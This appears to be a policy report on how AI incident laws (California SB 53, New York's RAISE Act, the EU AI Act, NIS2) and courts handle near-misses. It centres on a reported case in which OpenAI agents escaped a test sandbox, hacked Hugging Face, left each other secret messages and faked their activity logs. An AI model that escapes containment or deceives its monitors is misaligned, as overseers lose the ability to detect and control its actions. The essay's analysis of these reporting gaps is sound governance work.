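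However, Bonta knew more about OpenAI by November 2026, and had a list of 80 incidents. In 2025 his office was also looking into the company's plan to restructure, which gave him another way to put pressure on it in private and so less need to sue.

The length of each delay also depends on whether it is measured from the incident or from the discovery that an AI system was involved. OpenAI said publicly that its models were responsible for the hack, so California could begin investigating a known cause. After a suicide or a shooting, someone first has to find the conversations with the chatbot, and then lawyers argue about whether those conversations made any difference. A year between a death and a lawsuit may include many months in which no official had reason to suspect an AI system.

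California's lawyers could also learn from work that other states had done before the hack. Florida had already accused OpenAI of deception and public nuisance, and others had spent months examining the company's safety promises. If the hack had happened in 2024, prosecutors might not yet have considered suing an AI developer. So the fast response to the near-miss may be partly due to earlier harms, just as the collision near Reagan National Airport made investigators quicker to take up a later close call.

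The total number of lawsuits can mislead in the opposite direction, by exaggerating how much stronger the response to deaths is. Eight states have sued over the chatbot and one over the hack, but the chatbot disputes are older. When the parents' lawsuit was 118 days old, no state had sued OpenAI over its chatbot. A fair count would compare the two responses at the same age, and the hack will not be as old as the parents' suit was in mid-November 2026 until autumn 2027.

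The difference in remedies is easier to explain. Florida can ask for damages and restitution because it says its residents have suffered. California could hardly ask for much compensation because the public had lost almost nothing, and Hugging Face, which did lose something, was on good terms with OpenAI. The hack also had no victim who would campaign for restrictions, since Hugging Face's chief executive concluded from it that defenders everywhere should have broad access to AI.

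Novelty strengthened the response to the near-miss. By 2026 people had worried about chatbots and teenagers for some time, but a model that broke out of a test and attacked another company on its own was new to most of them. The first near-miss of its kind should be the most alarming, which would explain why OpenAI's disclosure drew so many formal responses and the later ones drew fewer. If so, a similar hack in 2027 might lead to no lawsuit, even if it did somewhat more damage.

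Politics may have helped both kinds of case. Most state attorneys general have to win elections, and congressional elections were held on 3 November. Officials from both parties opposed AI companies: Hawley and the attorneys general of Alabama and Florida are Republicans, and Bonta is a Democrat. California sued thirteen days after the vote, so Bonta probably did not time the suit to win that election. But he and the others had opened their investigations during the campaign, when public worry about AI was high.

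Because of these differences, the incidents don't show how much less seriously officials treat a near-miss than an actual harm. Measuring that would require two hacks by equally dangerous models, one that reached a company's test data and one that reached a hospital's life-support systems. The chatbot cases involve a different danger, in which a product slowly affects vulnerable people who chose to use it. California's lawsuit shows that an AI incident can lead to serious legal action without a death or an injury, but a hack with victims might have led to many more such lawsuits, and sooner.

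### What the public wanted

Pollsters found strong support for regulation in the months after the disclosures. The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 American adults between 24 and 28 September. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64 percent said AI was developing too fast and 8 percent said too slowly. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to make sure AI stays under human control.

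The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 86 percent of respondents supported making AI developers meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development, and 9 percent opposed it. Given four options for the pace of AI, 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47 percent wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* likewise reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

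The hack probably does not explain all of this. Quinnipiac also asked in both March and September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. In September, 53 percent expected more harm, which the pollsters described as little changed from March. If the July disclosures had transformed the public's view of AI, this figure should have moved. But the question is an imperfect test, because someone could find the hack terrifying and still not expect it to affect daily life.

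Two months after the most widely reported attack by AI agents acting on their own, Quinnipiac also asked which worried people more, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents. Fifty-two percent chose human misuse and 33 percent chose autonomous agents. This fits the finding that people condemn intended harm more than accidents, but without an earlier result, we can't tell whether the attack raised the 33 percent from a much lower figure.

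Between July and the end of September, Coxon also resigned, leaders of AI companies called for a slowdown, and, while the Associated Press poll was under way, Axios published its report about tens of thousands of potential incidents. On the poll's last day, OpenAI said it would not release a new model that had done badly in safety tests. To isolate the effect of the hack, a pollster would have had to ask the same questions just before and just after 21 July, or compare people who had heard of the hack with similar people who had not.

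Public support also puts less pressure on politicians than one might expect from these percentages. In the Associated Press poll, about four in ten people trusted neither the Democrats nor the Republicans to handle AI, and nearly two in ten trusted both equally. If most voters see no difference between the parties on AI, a politician gains little from taking the popular side. A rule can then have near-unanimous support for years without being adopted, particularly when the president opposes slowing AI development for fear of giving China an advantage.

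### Publicity without binding consequences

Officials paid far more attention to the hack than its damage alone would have justified. But the table of official responses lists none of the measures that matter most to a developer, such as fines, binding orders and new laws. California's law requiring developers to report serious AI incidents did not cover the hack, mainly because it had not killed or injured anyone, and legislators have since tried to amend that law.

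This could mean that near-misses get publicity but, unlike actual harms, don't lead to laws. Senate Bill 243 seems to fit that pattern, since it followed the death of a child. But Newsom signed it almost a year after Garcia sued, and in early December 2026 the hack had been public for only four and a half months. At the same point after the lawsuit, Senate Bill 243 was still a bill, and anyone judging the response to chatbot deaths then would have wrongly concluded that they too had produced only publicity.

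An investigation can also change a company's behaviour before any court rules. OpenAI published detailed reports, tightened its safeguards and cancelled the release of a model while states were demanding records and threatening legal action. It might have done this anyway to reassure customers or avoid another embarrassing breach. Companies can easily reverse voluntary changes once attention fades, which is the main reason it matters whether binding requirements follow.

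Of the responses so far, California's suit is the most likely to have a binding consequence. If a judge orders OpenAI to change how it tests its models, that would be strong evidence against the prediction that governments will do little about anything short of a disaster. A settlement with a payment and a few promises would be weaker evidence, because companies often settle to avoid the cost of a trial. If the judge dismisses the case because the public suffered too little harm, officials will have tried to act on a near-miss, but the law will have stopped them.

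## How AI laws and courts treat events that caused no harm

The law had already limited California's response once before the state sued OpenAI. OpenAI's models had hacked another company, Hugging Face, but Senate Bill 53, California's AI safety law, did not require OpenAI to tell the state. At a legislative hearing on 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services acknowledged that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

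### California's four kinds of incident

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A developer that discovers a "critical safety incident" has 15 days to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, lists four kinds of event that count:

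- Someone accesses, changes or copies a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. It does so outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

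A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

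The first three kinds of incident must be reported only once they cause harm. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of the world's most powerful model, SB 53 would not require the developer to report the theft until somebody was hurt.

The harm also has to be either physical or enormous. Suppose the agents at both prescription companies ran on a frontier model. The second company's $50 million loss is a twentieth of SB 53's catastrophic threshold, so the model's developer would not have to report it unless a patient became ill without medicine. The developer would not have to report the first company's incident either, so SB 53 would treat the two companies equally.

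In the statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, even the rule on imminent danger applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents. When such an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. If a model had taken over a hospital's ventilators but had not yet hurt anyone, the 24-hour rule, read literally, would not apply, because the loss of control had not caused an injury.

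The committee's staff seem to have expected the law to cover more. They give a developer's discovery that its model helped create a bioweapon as an example of an event that requires immediate notice. On the same literal reading, that discovery might not qualify until someone used the weapon.

### The clause about deception

The fourth kind of incident is the only one that doesn't require harm, and the Hugging Face hack arguably met most of its conditions. Mission Local reports that METR found OpenAI's agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking a log deceives anyone who relies on it to monitor the agents.

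The exception for tests in California's AI law covers only a test designed to elicit the deception itself. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack and had not asked them to mislead OpenAI. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* described the exception more broadly, reporting that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The other three clauses don't mention tests.

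The hardest condition to meet is a materially increased catastrophic risk. An unsupervised cyberattack is one of the listed kinds of conduct, so the hack was relevant evidence. But the deception must also be evidence that 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage has become more likely, and reasonable people could disagree on whether it is. A developer that doesn't want to report can point out that its agents were only looking for test answers.

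Snow spoke about two weeks before METR published its findings, so he may not have known about the faked logs. In September his office told Mission Local that the law was never meant to require a report each time an AI company had a cybersecurity problem. That describes the law fairly but doesn't explain why the deception clause didn't apply. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) concludes that no AI breakout so far has clearly met California's definition.

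Other parts of SB 53 don't depend on harm. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The law also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a "specific and substantial danger" to the public, for instance by warning the attorney general. But LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the company itself has no duty to report such a danger to the Office of Emergency Services.

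Even if a developer reported a near-miss, the public might not hear about it. According to CalMatters (2025), people cannot obtain the reports through public-records requests, and the versions legislators see may leave out whatever companies call trade secrets. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual summary that does not name the companies. Officials would know about the near-miss, but it would not get the publicity that drove much of the response to the hack.

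### Attempts to strengthen the law

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against a year earlier. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing. OpenAI defined these incidents as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information.

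Because the definition uses the word "could," it might cover an attack that a safeguard stopped. But it fits the Hugging Face hack much better than it fits other near-misses. It would not cover an agent that switched off its own developer's monitoring, or one that tried to erase a database it already had permission to use.

OpenAI may also have had a commercial motive. Darren Kimura, a chief executive, said that competitors might be less able than OpenAI to afford stronger safeguards (cited in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). That is a reason to check the proposal's details, but the proposal could still be a good one even if it helps OpenAI.

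The legislative session ended ten days after OpenAI's request, and the definition of a critical safety incident did not change. In September, Governor Newsom signed a separate law that sets up certification for independent organisations that check AI models for safety risks. His *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) followed on 18 September and mentions agents that worked together to defeat companies' security protocols. Newsom told state agencies to develop safety recommendations.

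At another hearing in late October, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan promised a "comprehensive" package of AI bills once the legislature returned (Leathley, 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*). In early December, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (Wolffe, 2026) reported that Newsom planned an order to help agencies carry out new AI safety laws faster, though the legislature had not yet passed those laws. The hack has therefore affected California's plans, but developers still have no new duty to report the next hack.

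### Earlier drafts that covered near-misses

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that he still thought it was a strong law. In September he told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the hack. Wiener is probably right, because SB 1047 would have required developers to report events that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. One example listed in the bill was a model acting on its own in a way no user had requested.

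New York's legislature used a similar definition in the RAISE Act, which it passed in June 2025. A large developer would have had 72 hours to report an event that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", such as the theft or escape of a model's weights or a critical failure of its controls. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, but developers would have had to report such events even if no critical harm occurred.

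New York then amended the act to bring it closer to California's law. Fischer and Presta describe the amended definition and the one in Illinois's SB 315 as essentially the same as SB 53's. The New York and Illinois laws both take effect at the beginning of 2027 and keep the 72-hour deadline. New York developers will therefore have to report sooner than California developers, but about far fewer events than the legislature first intended.

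Before SB 53 passed, amendments also limited some kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm" and cut the maximum penalty for a violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to the committee's analysis.

The EU also narrowed its AI Act before adopting it. The European Commission's 2021 proposal defined a serious incident as one that "leads, might have led or might lead" to death or other specified harms, but the final text kept only "leads". The EU's rules on medical devices still use the broader wording, so a manufacturer may have to report a fault that could have killed a patient but didn't. European legislators had therefore already required another industry to report near-misses when they wrote the AI Act.

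### The European Union's AI Act

Article 3(49) of the AI Act, which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

- a person's death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
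- serious harm to property or the environment.

The third result doesn't require an injury. If an agent exposed people's medical records, that could violate their right to privacy even if nobody misused the records. The other three require harm, and some are hard to meet. A power cut that engineers repaired within hours might not count, because the disruption must be both serious and irreversible.

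Two articles use this definition. Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". The Commission has published a template for these reports, and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that filing a report does not count as an admission of wrongdoing.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to report serious incidents. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) explains that these reports go to national market surveillance authorities, the agencies that check the safety of products on sale. Providers usually have up to 15 days to report, but less for deaths and the most disruptive incidents. The European Commission lists detecting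 risks early among the aims of Article 73, which is hard to do when the definition of a serious incident mostly requires harm.

A separate duty in Article 20 partly fills this gap. A provider that learns its high-risk system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must investigate and immediately inform the authorities. A near-miss could reveal such a risk, but the duty doesn't apply to general-purpose models as such. It also concerns a continuing danger, so a provider that quickly fixed the fault might decide it had nothing to report.

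The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, adds detail to Article 55. Its deadlines for a first report range from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms, with five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. It mentions near-misses only as something to include in a serious incident report, if they form a pattern that seems connected to the incident. A developer could therefore follow the Code without disclosing any near-misses until a related serious incident had occurred.

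### Was the Hugging Face hack reportable in Europe?

OpenAI notified the AI Office about the hack, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. Bastians and Herbosch argue in Lawfare (*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, 2026) that the hack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta think the definition of a serious incident arguably didn't cover it, because nobody died or was injured, no critical infrastructure failed, and no fundamental rights were violated or property seriously harmed. They add that the Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents but isn't binding.

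The text of the Act suggests two ways a similar hack could escape the reporting duty. First, the agents might do less damage. If they had broken into Hugging Face and found only empty folders, it would be harder to argue that anyone had suffered serious harm, even though the models would have shown the same ability and willingness to break in.

The other is that the models might not be on the market yet. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a legal commentary on a Chinese business site, notes that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development before release. KQED reports that the models in the hack included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI had not released. If only the unreleased model had taken part, OpenAI would have had a stronger argument that the duty didn't apply, even though developers understand the behaviour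 of their newest models least.

This uncertainty leaves much to the developer, as a later case shows. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* says that OpenAI filed no formal report about another incident, "RubyGems", although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv notes that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident has to be to require a report.

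The AI Office can still investigate without settling that question. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, says the Office asked both companies for information about their models' intrusions after finding their voluntary disclosures insufficient. The Office has had the power to enforce these rules since August. But it can only ask about incidents it knows of, which is partly why a reporting duty exists.

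### A cybersecurity law that defines near-misses

The EU's NIS2 directive sets cybersecurity rules for organisations in sectors such as energy, health and digital services. It defines a near miss as an event that could have compromised data or services but that "was successfully prevented from materialising or that did not materialise". The definition therefore covers both events that a safeguard stopped and events that the organisation avoided by luck.

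Organisations must report significant incidents, with an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. An incident is significant if it has caused, or could cause, severe disruption or financial loss. An organisation may therefore have to report a break-in that has done little damage so far, provided it has compromised the organisation's data or services. Reporting near-misses is voluntary.

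If NIS2 covered both prescription companies, the second would have to send its warning within a day, while the first could choose whether to report the blocked command. NIS2 also places the duty on the organisation whose systems are at risk, so it would not require the agent's developer to report what the agent had tried to do to a customer's database.

| Law | Trigger | Does harm have to occur? | Deadline | Recipient |
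|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, first three clauses | Misuse of weights, catastrophe or loss of control | Yes | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
| California SB 53, deception clause | Deception that shows increased catastrophic risk | No | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York RAISE Act, as passed in 2025 | Critical harm, or evidence of increased risk of it | No | 72 hours | Attorney general and homeland security division |
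| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Essentially the same as SB 53 | Usually | 72 hours | State of New York |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident involving a powerful general-purpose model | Usually | Without undue delay | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident involving a high-risk system | Usually | Up to 15 days | National market surveillance authority |
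| NIS2, significant incident | Compromised data or services, with severe effects or the potential for them | Compromise, but not severe loss | 24 hours for a first warning | National cybersecurity response team or authority |
| NIS2, near miss | Event that could have compromised data or services | No | None, because it is voluntary | National cybersecurity response team or authority |

In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 percent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near-misses.

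### Why legislators chose harm

The main advantage of harm-based triggers is certainty. A developer that fails to report under SB 53 can face a penalty of up to $1 million, so it needs to know in advance which events count. A death is usually easy to recognise, but identifying a near-miss requires a judgement about what "could have" happened. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups made a similar complaint about the law's protection for employees who report a "specific and substantial danger". They called those terms inherently subjective and wanted a clearer boundary.

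But it can be unclear whether a harm-based trigger has been met. People may agree that a patient died but disagree about whether an AI system caused the death, as in the lawsuits over chatbots. DLA Piper reports that companies have widely criticised the terms in the EU's definition as vague, although most of those terms describe harm. A trigger can also be precise without requiring harm. For example, "the model got into a computer that its developer had no permission to use" would have covered the Hugging Face hack, and investigators could check it at least as easily as the cause of an injury.

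Another reason is workload. California's Office of Emergency Services must review every critical safety incident report that developers send. If developers reported 20,000 near-misses a year and each took an official half a day to review, the reviews would take 10,000 working days, a year's work for about 45 full-time staff.

A broad duty could also make developers report too much. If a company can be fined for leaving out an event but not for including one, its lawyers will tell it to report anything doubtful. Officials could then miss the important reports, much as the 90 reports of close calls with helicopters at Reagan National Airport were lost among more than 172,000 others.

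These are good reasons to set a high threshold, but the threshold doesn't have to depend on harm. A law could require reports only of events that put many lives at risk, whether or not anyone died. That would limit the number of reports while still covering the most dangerous near-misses. It would be somewhat harder to apply, because someone would have to estimate the danger, but other parts of SB 53 already require developers of frontier models to assess catastrophic risks.

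Business groups also objected that a company may not know all the facts within 15 days, and that criminals or foreign governments might steal sensitive information from the state. The first objection is easy to answer, because SB 53 lets developers amend a report later. The second may be more serious for near-misses than for accidents, since a report could describe a weakness that the developer hasn't fixed yet.

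Political compromise also mattered. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that legislators weakened SB 53 after the technology industry lobbied them. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he had written that California couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but that regulation had to be based on empirical evidence.

That second demand makes the harm requirement hard to defend. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence about AI risks so that legislators neither act too early nor wait too long. Near-misses are some of the best evidence available before a disaster, and a law that collects reports mainly after people have been hurt will produce most of its evidence too late.

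### Why private lawsuits rarely fill the gap

When regulators have no power to act, people who were put at risk can still try to sue. To win a negligence case in most common-law countries, they have to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take enough care, and so caused them damage. As the American judge Benjamin Cardozo put it in 1928, quoting an older legal textbook, "Proof of negligence in the air, so to speak, will not do." The first prescription company's customers could perhaps prove the first two but not the damage.

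Being exposed to a serious risk usually doesn't count as damage. In 2007, Britain's highest court rejected claims from workers whose employers had negligently exposed them to asbestos. The workers had symptomless scars on the lining of their lungs and feared developing a fatal disease. The judges decided that neither the scars, the risk nor the fear was enough to sue over.

Some courts are more generous to plaintiffs. In 1999, West Virginia's highest court ruled that people exposed to toxic substances could recover the cost of medical tests without being ill. If other courts applied the same idea to AI, a company that had narrowly escaped a disaster might recover the cost of checking its systems from the developer. But the developer would then pay only for the checks, which could cost far less than the disaster it had risked.

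Many American courts don't allow a negligence claim for a purely financial loss, so even the second company's pharmacies, which lost money, might have to rely on their contracts. The first company's pharmacies could also have a contract claim if the company had promised better safeguards than it had in place. But without a loss, they would probably win only a token sum, which wouldn't cover a lawyer's fee.

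American federal courts also require standing, which means that a person who sues must have suffered a concrete injury. Congress can't remove this requirement by passing a law that lets anyone sue. The leading case, *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), closely resembles the example of the two prescription companies.

TransUnion, a credit-reporting company, offered a service that warned businesses if a customer's name matched one on a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. The service compared only first and last names, so it wrongly flagged thousands of people. One of them, Sergio Ramirez, tried to buy a car, and the dealer refused to sell it to him. He sued on behalf of 8,185 people with the same kind of false warning in their files.

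During the seven months that the case covered, TransUnion sent businesses misleading reports on 1,853 class members. The other 6,332 had the same false warning in their files, but no business received their reports in that period. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that only the first group could seek damages for TransUnion's careless procedures. The majority compared a false warning that stayed in a file to an insulting letter that its writer leaves in a desk drawer.

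TransUnion had made the same mistake about everyone in both groups, and often the only difference was whether someone had applied for credit. The Court accepted that people can ask a judge to *prevent* a future harm if it is sufficiently likely and imminent. But that is difficult after a near-miss, because the company can say it has fixed the fault, and the people at risk may not know that anything happened. The Court noted that the 6,332 had not shown that they knew about the warnings in their files, so it was hard for them to claim that worrying about the warnings had harmed them.

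State courts don't have to follow the federal rule on standing, but state laws can have a similar effect. Under California's unfair competition law, a private person can sue only after losing money or property, while the attorney general can sue without showing such a loss. If the public-interest group that sued OpenAI in September is relying on that law, it may have to show that the hack cost it money or property.

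Hugging Face could show a loss more easily than most, since it had to pay for an investigation and repairs. But Fischer and Presta point out that a claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, also requires proof that the attacker *intentionally* accessed a computer without permission, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended that. The need to prove intent, which makes it hard to treat an AI near-miss as a criminal attempt, can therefore also be an obstacle when the victim has suffered a real loss.

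Public authorities are in a better position than private plaintiffs because they can often enforce a law without showing that anyone has lost anything. But the company must still have broken a law. If a developer made no false promises and followed its own safety framework, and its model's dangerous mistake hurt nobody, it may not have broken one.

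## Penalties set by the harm risked

A legislature could close that gap by penalising a company for creating a serious danger, whether or not anyone gets hurt. The penalty would depend on how much harm the company risked and how likely that harm was. Philosophers who think luck has no bearing on what an offender deserves would favour this, but the main argument for risk-based penalties is economic and doesn't depend on blame.

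### When a company can't pay for the harm

Suppose an AI developer can save $60 million by skipping some safety work before it releases a model. Skipping the work leaves a 2 percent chance that the model will do $5 billion of harm. The expected harm is 2 percent of $5 billion, or $100 million, so the work is worth doing.

A government can sometimes get the developer to do the work without punishing near-misses. If the developer must pay the full $5 billion when the harm occurs, taking the risk costs an expected $100 million and saves only $60 million. Risk-takers do discount a penalty that comes only with harm, as Kadish argued, but the government can offset the discount by raising the penalty. The less likely the harm, the higher the penalty must be. To outweigh a saving of $60 million, it must exceed $600 million if the chance of harm is 10 percent, $3 billion if it is 2 percent, and $30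 billion if it is 0.2 percent.

Raising the penalty stops working once the amount needed to deter a developer exceeds what it owns. A developer with $1 billion can't lose more than that, so a 2 percent chance of ruin costs it only $20 million on average. It will skip the safety work even if the penalty rises to $30 billion. A guaranteed $100 million fine for releasing the model without that work would change its decision, and the developer could pay it.

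Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, makes this argument and adds that if someone has too little money to be deterred even by a penalty on the act itself, the state may have to prevent the act, for example with a court order. The same would be true of an AI model with a 2 percent chance of doing $5 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $100 billion, and few companies could pay a penalty that large, so a regulator would do better to stop the release.

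Shavell thinks penalties for harm are sometimes better than penalties for risk. A state may not know how dangerous an exposed live wire is, because it doesn't know how likely anyone is to step on it. If someone does, the state can measure the injury. Waiting for harm is also cheaper. If a risk leads to harm one time in fifty, an agency that punishes the risk handles fifty times as many cases as one that punishes only the harm.

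In *Economic Analysis of Public Law Enforcement and Criminal Law* (2003), Shavell adds that people who cause accidents usually can't escape being sued, so making them pay for the harm should normally make them careful enough. This gives little support for fining the first prescription company, which already has a good reason to spend $200,000 on a second filter because it could lose $50 million of its own money. The case for risk-based penalties is much stronger where an AI system could do more harm than its developer could pay for.

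The same work casts doubt on one remedy California wants from OpenAI, the surrender of profits from risky practices. Shavell points out that taking away a wrongdoer's gain only just deters him, and fails to if the court underestimates the gain even slightly. If the developer saved $60 million and a judge estimated $50 million, the developer would still keep $10 million, however much harm it had risked.

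### Britain's offence of creating a risk

Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect workers and the public from danger as far as is reasonably practicable. An employer that fails to do so commits an offence even if nobody gets hurt. The Sentencing Council's *Health and Safety Offences, Corporate Manslaughter and Food Safety and Hygiene Offences*, the guideline judges have followed since 2016, states, "The offence is in creating a risk of harm."

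A judge first rates the company's culpability, from low to very high. Ignoring employees' concerns or failing to make changes after an earlier incident can make it high, so a near-miss that a company ignored may count against it later. The judge then finds the harm category from how serious the possible harm was and how likely it was:

| Likelihood of harm | Level A: death or the gravest injuries | Level B: other serious, lasting injuries | Level C: lesser injuries |
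|---|---|---|---|
| High | Category 1 | Category 2 | Category 3 |
| Medium | Category 2 | Category 3 | Category 4 |
| Low | Category 3 | Category 4 | Category 4 |

For a large organisation with high culpability, the Sentencing Council sets starting fines of £2.4 million in category 1, £1.1 million in category 2, £540,000 in category 3 and £240,000 in category 4.

The judge considers actual harm only after this. If the breach was a significant cause of harm, the judge must consider moving the case up a category, or well up within the range for its category. The judge must consider the same increase if the breach exposed a number of people to danger, even if it injured none of them.

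Suppose a large factory leaves a machine unguarded, with a medium chance of killing someone. The case starts in category 2, at £1.1 million. If the machine kills a worker, the judge may move the case to category 1, at £2.4 million. If the machine only bruises a worker, the case stays in category 2, because a judge should not move it up for a harm less serious than the one the company risked.

So luck still affects the fine in Britain, but in this example a death roughly doubles it. Under the Model Penal Code, a death multiplies the maximum penalty for recklessness by ten. The public may accept the British approach more readily than identical fines, since many participants in the experiments on luck wanted some extra punishment for a worse result.

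The Act could apply to an AI system that endangered people's health, for instance by giving hospital patients the wrong doses. It wouldn't help much with an event like the Hugging Face hack, which put data at risk rather than people's health.

### How nuclear regulators grade a near-miss

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) expresses likelihood in numbers, rather than in words as British judges do, through a programme it set up after the accident at Three Mile Island. When something goes wrong at a reactor, its analysts take the failures that occurred as given and calculate the probability that further failures would have damaged the reactor core, which they call the conditional core damage probability. If equipment was broken but no emergency occurred, they calculate how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted.

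According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), an event generally counts as a "precursor" if the result is at least one in a million. The threshold is one in 10,000 for an "important" precursor and one in 1,000 for a "significant" one. The NRC includes significant precursors in its annual reports to Congress. An initial screening removes about 85 percent of the reports that plants send in, so most never need a full calculation. This partly addresses the concern that near-misses would overwhelm officials.

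The most recent significant precursor on the NRC's 2024 list is from Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant where a valve had stuck open before Three Mile Island. In February 2002, cracks were found in nozzles on the lid of the reactor vessel, and the lid itself had deteriorated. Two of the plant's emergency cooling systems might also have failed. The NRC put the added chance of core damage at 6 in 1,000. In an older event on the list, in March 1978, operators at the Rancho Seco plant in California relied on a faulty instrument reading and were slow to restore cooling water. The NRC's figure for that event is three in ten, fifty times the figure for Davis-Besse, though neither plant's core was damaged.

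These grades measure how dangerous an event was, regardless of who was at fault. The NRC includes equipment that was out of service for routine maintenance, which may be nobody's fault, and it has a separate process for judging how much risk a plant's own poor performance created. An AI regulator could also judge danger and fault separately, treating a near-miss as urgent because the danger was high while still deciding that the company had done nothing to deserve a fine.

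### Ranking two AI incidents

Suppose an AI agent that schedules maintenance for an electricity company tries to install faulty software on every substation at once. The company has two safeguards against a blackout. An automatic test misses such faults one time in ten, and a backup system fails to keep the power on one time in five. This time the test catches the fault, and there is no blackout. If the safeguards fail independently, the chance that both would have failed was one in ten times one in five, or 2 percent. A blackout would have caused $5 billion of harm.

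In the same week, an AI agent that pays a retailer's suppliers accepts forged invoices and sends $20 million to a fraudster. Once the agent accepts the invoices, the payment has a 90 percent chance of going through. A spending limit rules out a larger loss.

| | Blocked software update | Forged invoices |
|---|---|---|
| Actual loss | None | $20 million |
| Chance of harm after the agent's mistake | 2% | 90% |
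| Size of that harm | $5 billion | $20 million |
| Expected harm | $100 million | $18 million |

The electricity company's blocked update is more than five times as serious as the retailer's case in terms of expected harm. A regulator who looked only at losses would still investigate the retailer and ignore the electricity company.

But the 2 percent is an estimate. If the true chance was ten times higher, the expected harm was $1 billion, and if it was ten times lower, the expected harm was $10 million and the forged invoices were the more serious event. A tenfold error is easy to make, because being wrong by a factor of about three on each of the two safeguards is enough. The safeguards might also share a weakness, and if the backup always fails when the test does, the chance of a blackout was 10 percent.

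A regulator can decide which event to investigate first without knowing the exact probability of harm. The blocked update is more serious as long as the chance of a blackout was above 0.36 percent, or about one in 280. Broad categories also make many errors in the estimate less important. If an AI regulator borrowed the NRC's cut-off of one in 1,000, it would class the update as significant whether it put the chance of a blackout at 2 percent or 0.2 percent.

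Fines are harder to set, because if the fine equals the expected harm, a tenfold error in the probability makes the fine ten times too large or too small. Britain's grid reduces the effect of such mistakes. If a judge thought the blackout could have killed people and rated the likelihood as medium when it was really low, the starting fine for a large company with high culpability would be £1.1 million instead of £540,000. But either fine is tiny compared with an expected harm of $100 million, so the company might find it cheaper to keep taking the risk. The guideline's range goes up to £10 million, although judges can exceed it for very large organisations.

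### Paying in advance for a catastrophe

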